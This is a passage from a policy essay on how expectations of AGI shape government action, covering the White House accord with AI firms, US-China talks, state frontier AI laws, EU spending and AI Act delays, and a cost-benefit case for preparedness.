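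Two agreements followed within a week. The United States and China set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and began what Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Then Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Thirteen months after Krishnan had declared imminent AGI effectively disproven, the White House was using a term for something beyond AGI in the title of an official agreement.

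The commitments were more modest than the titles suggested. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary. The channel with China could help the two governments warn each other about an accident, but it gives neither a way to slow AI development. Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier in the month, and three days before the signing he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

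Expectations of superintelligence probably influenced the names of these agreements and helped persuade leaders to discuss the subject. The incidents explain more of the accord's contents, since auditors and internal controls are a common response when companies fail to control their operations. Rivalry with China is the most likely reason Trump went no further.

State legislators acted without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. In 2025, before Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, California and New York passed laws on frontier AI. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Legislators based both laws on the computing power used in training and the risk of catastrophic harm, so a company has much the same duties whether AGI is two years away or fifty.

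The bill that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders proposed in Congress depends more directly on expectations, because there would be little reason to ban superintelligent AI permanently if nobody could build it. The bill was still a proposal in early December.

### Does talk of AGI crowd out present harms?

Shrishak and Birhane think talk of AGI has led European officials to spend money on speculation and neglect people AI already affects. According to the forum post *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, the scientists' letter made the same point, listing discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental harm.

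According to the article, the European Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on GPT@EC, a generative AI tool for its own use that relies on existing cloud contracts. It paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million under those contracts between 2020 and 2024. The EU also wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the area around Dublin in 2023.

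Most of these costs aren't good evidence against AGI forecasts in particular. The cloud contracts predate ChatGPT, and an office would buy a tool like GPT@EC to save staff time whether or not AGI was close. The gigafactories are a stronger example because the Commission mentioned AGI when it argued for them. If AGI needs a new idea more than chips, the EU could spend billions on equipment that becomes outdated before anyone has that idea.

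Officials also have limited time, so if the 38 people on the EU's new team spend most of it on models that might escape human control, they will have less for other problems with the same models. But it is hard to tell how often this happens. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The amended law postponed them until December 2027 or later, according to The National Law Review. The Commission's stated reasons were to simplify the rules and give companies time to prepare, though critics could call the delay neglect of present harms. The same law also addressed some present harms by banning the use of AI to make intimate images of people without consent or sexual images of children.

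AGI talk may also help the largest companies, even when they ask for regulation, because officials tend to consult them first. The White House developed its August framework with the leading companies and doesn't plan to publish it. Fortune reported that smaller laboratories objected. Companies that can't read the rules will find it hard to prepare for them. However, the framework grew out of the government's concern about Mythos, so it is better evidence that frightening capabilities help incumbents than that AGI forecasts help them.

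### What if governments discount AGI?

Governments that dismiss AGI because one model disappoints may lose time they need. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would accept the popular story of an AI slowdown and that preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent. It noted that METR's measurements still showed rapid progress. Less than a year later, the White House designed a review process in about two months in response to Mythos. If officials had started in autumn 2025, they could have tested the process before they needed it.

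Legislation can take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A government that needs five years to pass and enforce a law has to start before most experts think AGI is five years away, while the chance of it arriving that soon is still small.

Even some sceptics' dates for AGI fall within governments' normal planning periods. Soon after GPT-5's release, Gary Marcus argued in The New York Times that governments should rethink policies based on inflated expectations. He estimated that AGI was about eight to 15 years away. The early end of that range is 2033, before the EU's next seven-year budget ends in 2034. Von der Leyen's critics were right to object to her sources, but Marcus's estimate supports her argument that the budget should leave room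 for surprises.

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* says the Commission's president should order an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the same political authority and urgency as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A good report could correct the weakness that the scientists found in her speech, because it could draw on evidence from people without shares to sell. The EU's AI Office has taken a smaller step. It convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI to assess where the technology is heading and how Europe could build or gain access to the best models, according to the European Commission.

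Officials can prepare for imminent AGI without being convinced it will happen, because some measures need less confidence than others. Suppose spending €100 million on testing models and planning for emergencies would prevent €10 billion of damage if AGI arrived within ten years, but achieve nothing otherwise. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of AGI in that time were above 1%. Spending €20 billion on gigafactories that would bring in €40 billion only if AGI arrived within ten years would require a chance above 50%. An official who thought the chance was 20% should pay for the testing, and build the gigafactories only if they would earn enough from ordinary uses of AI.
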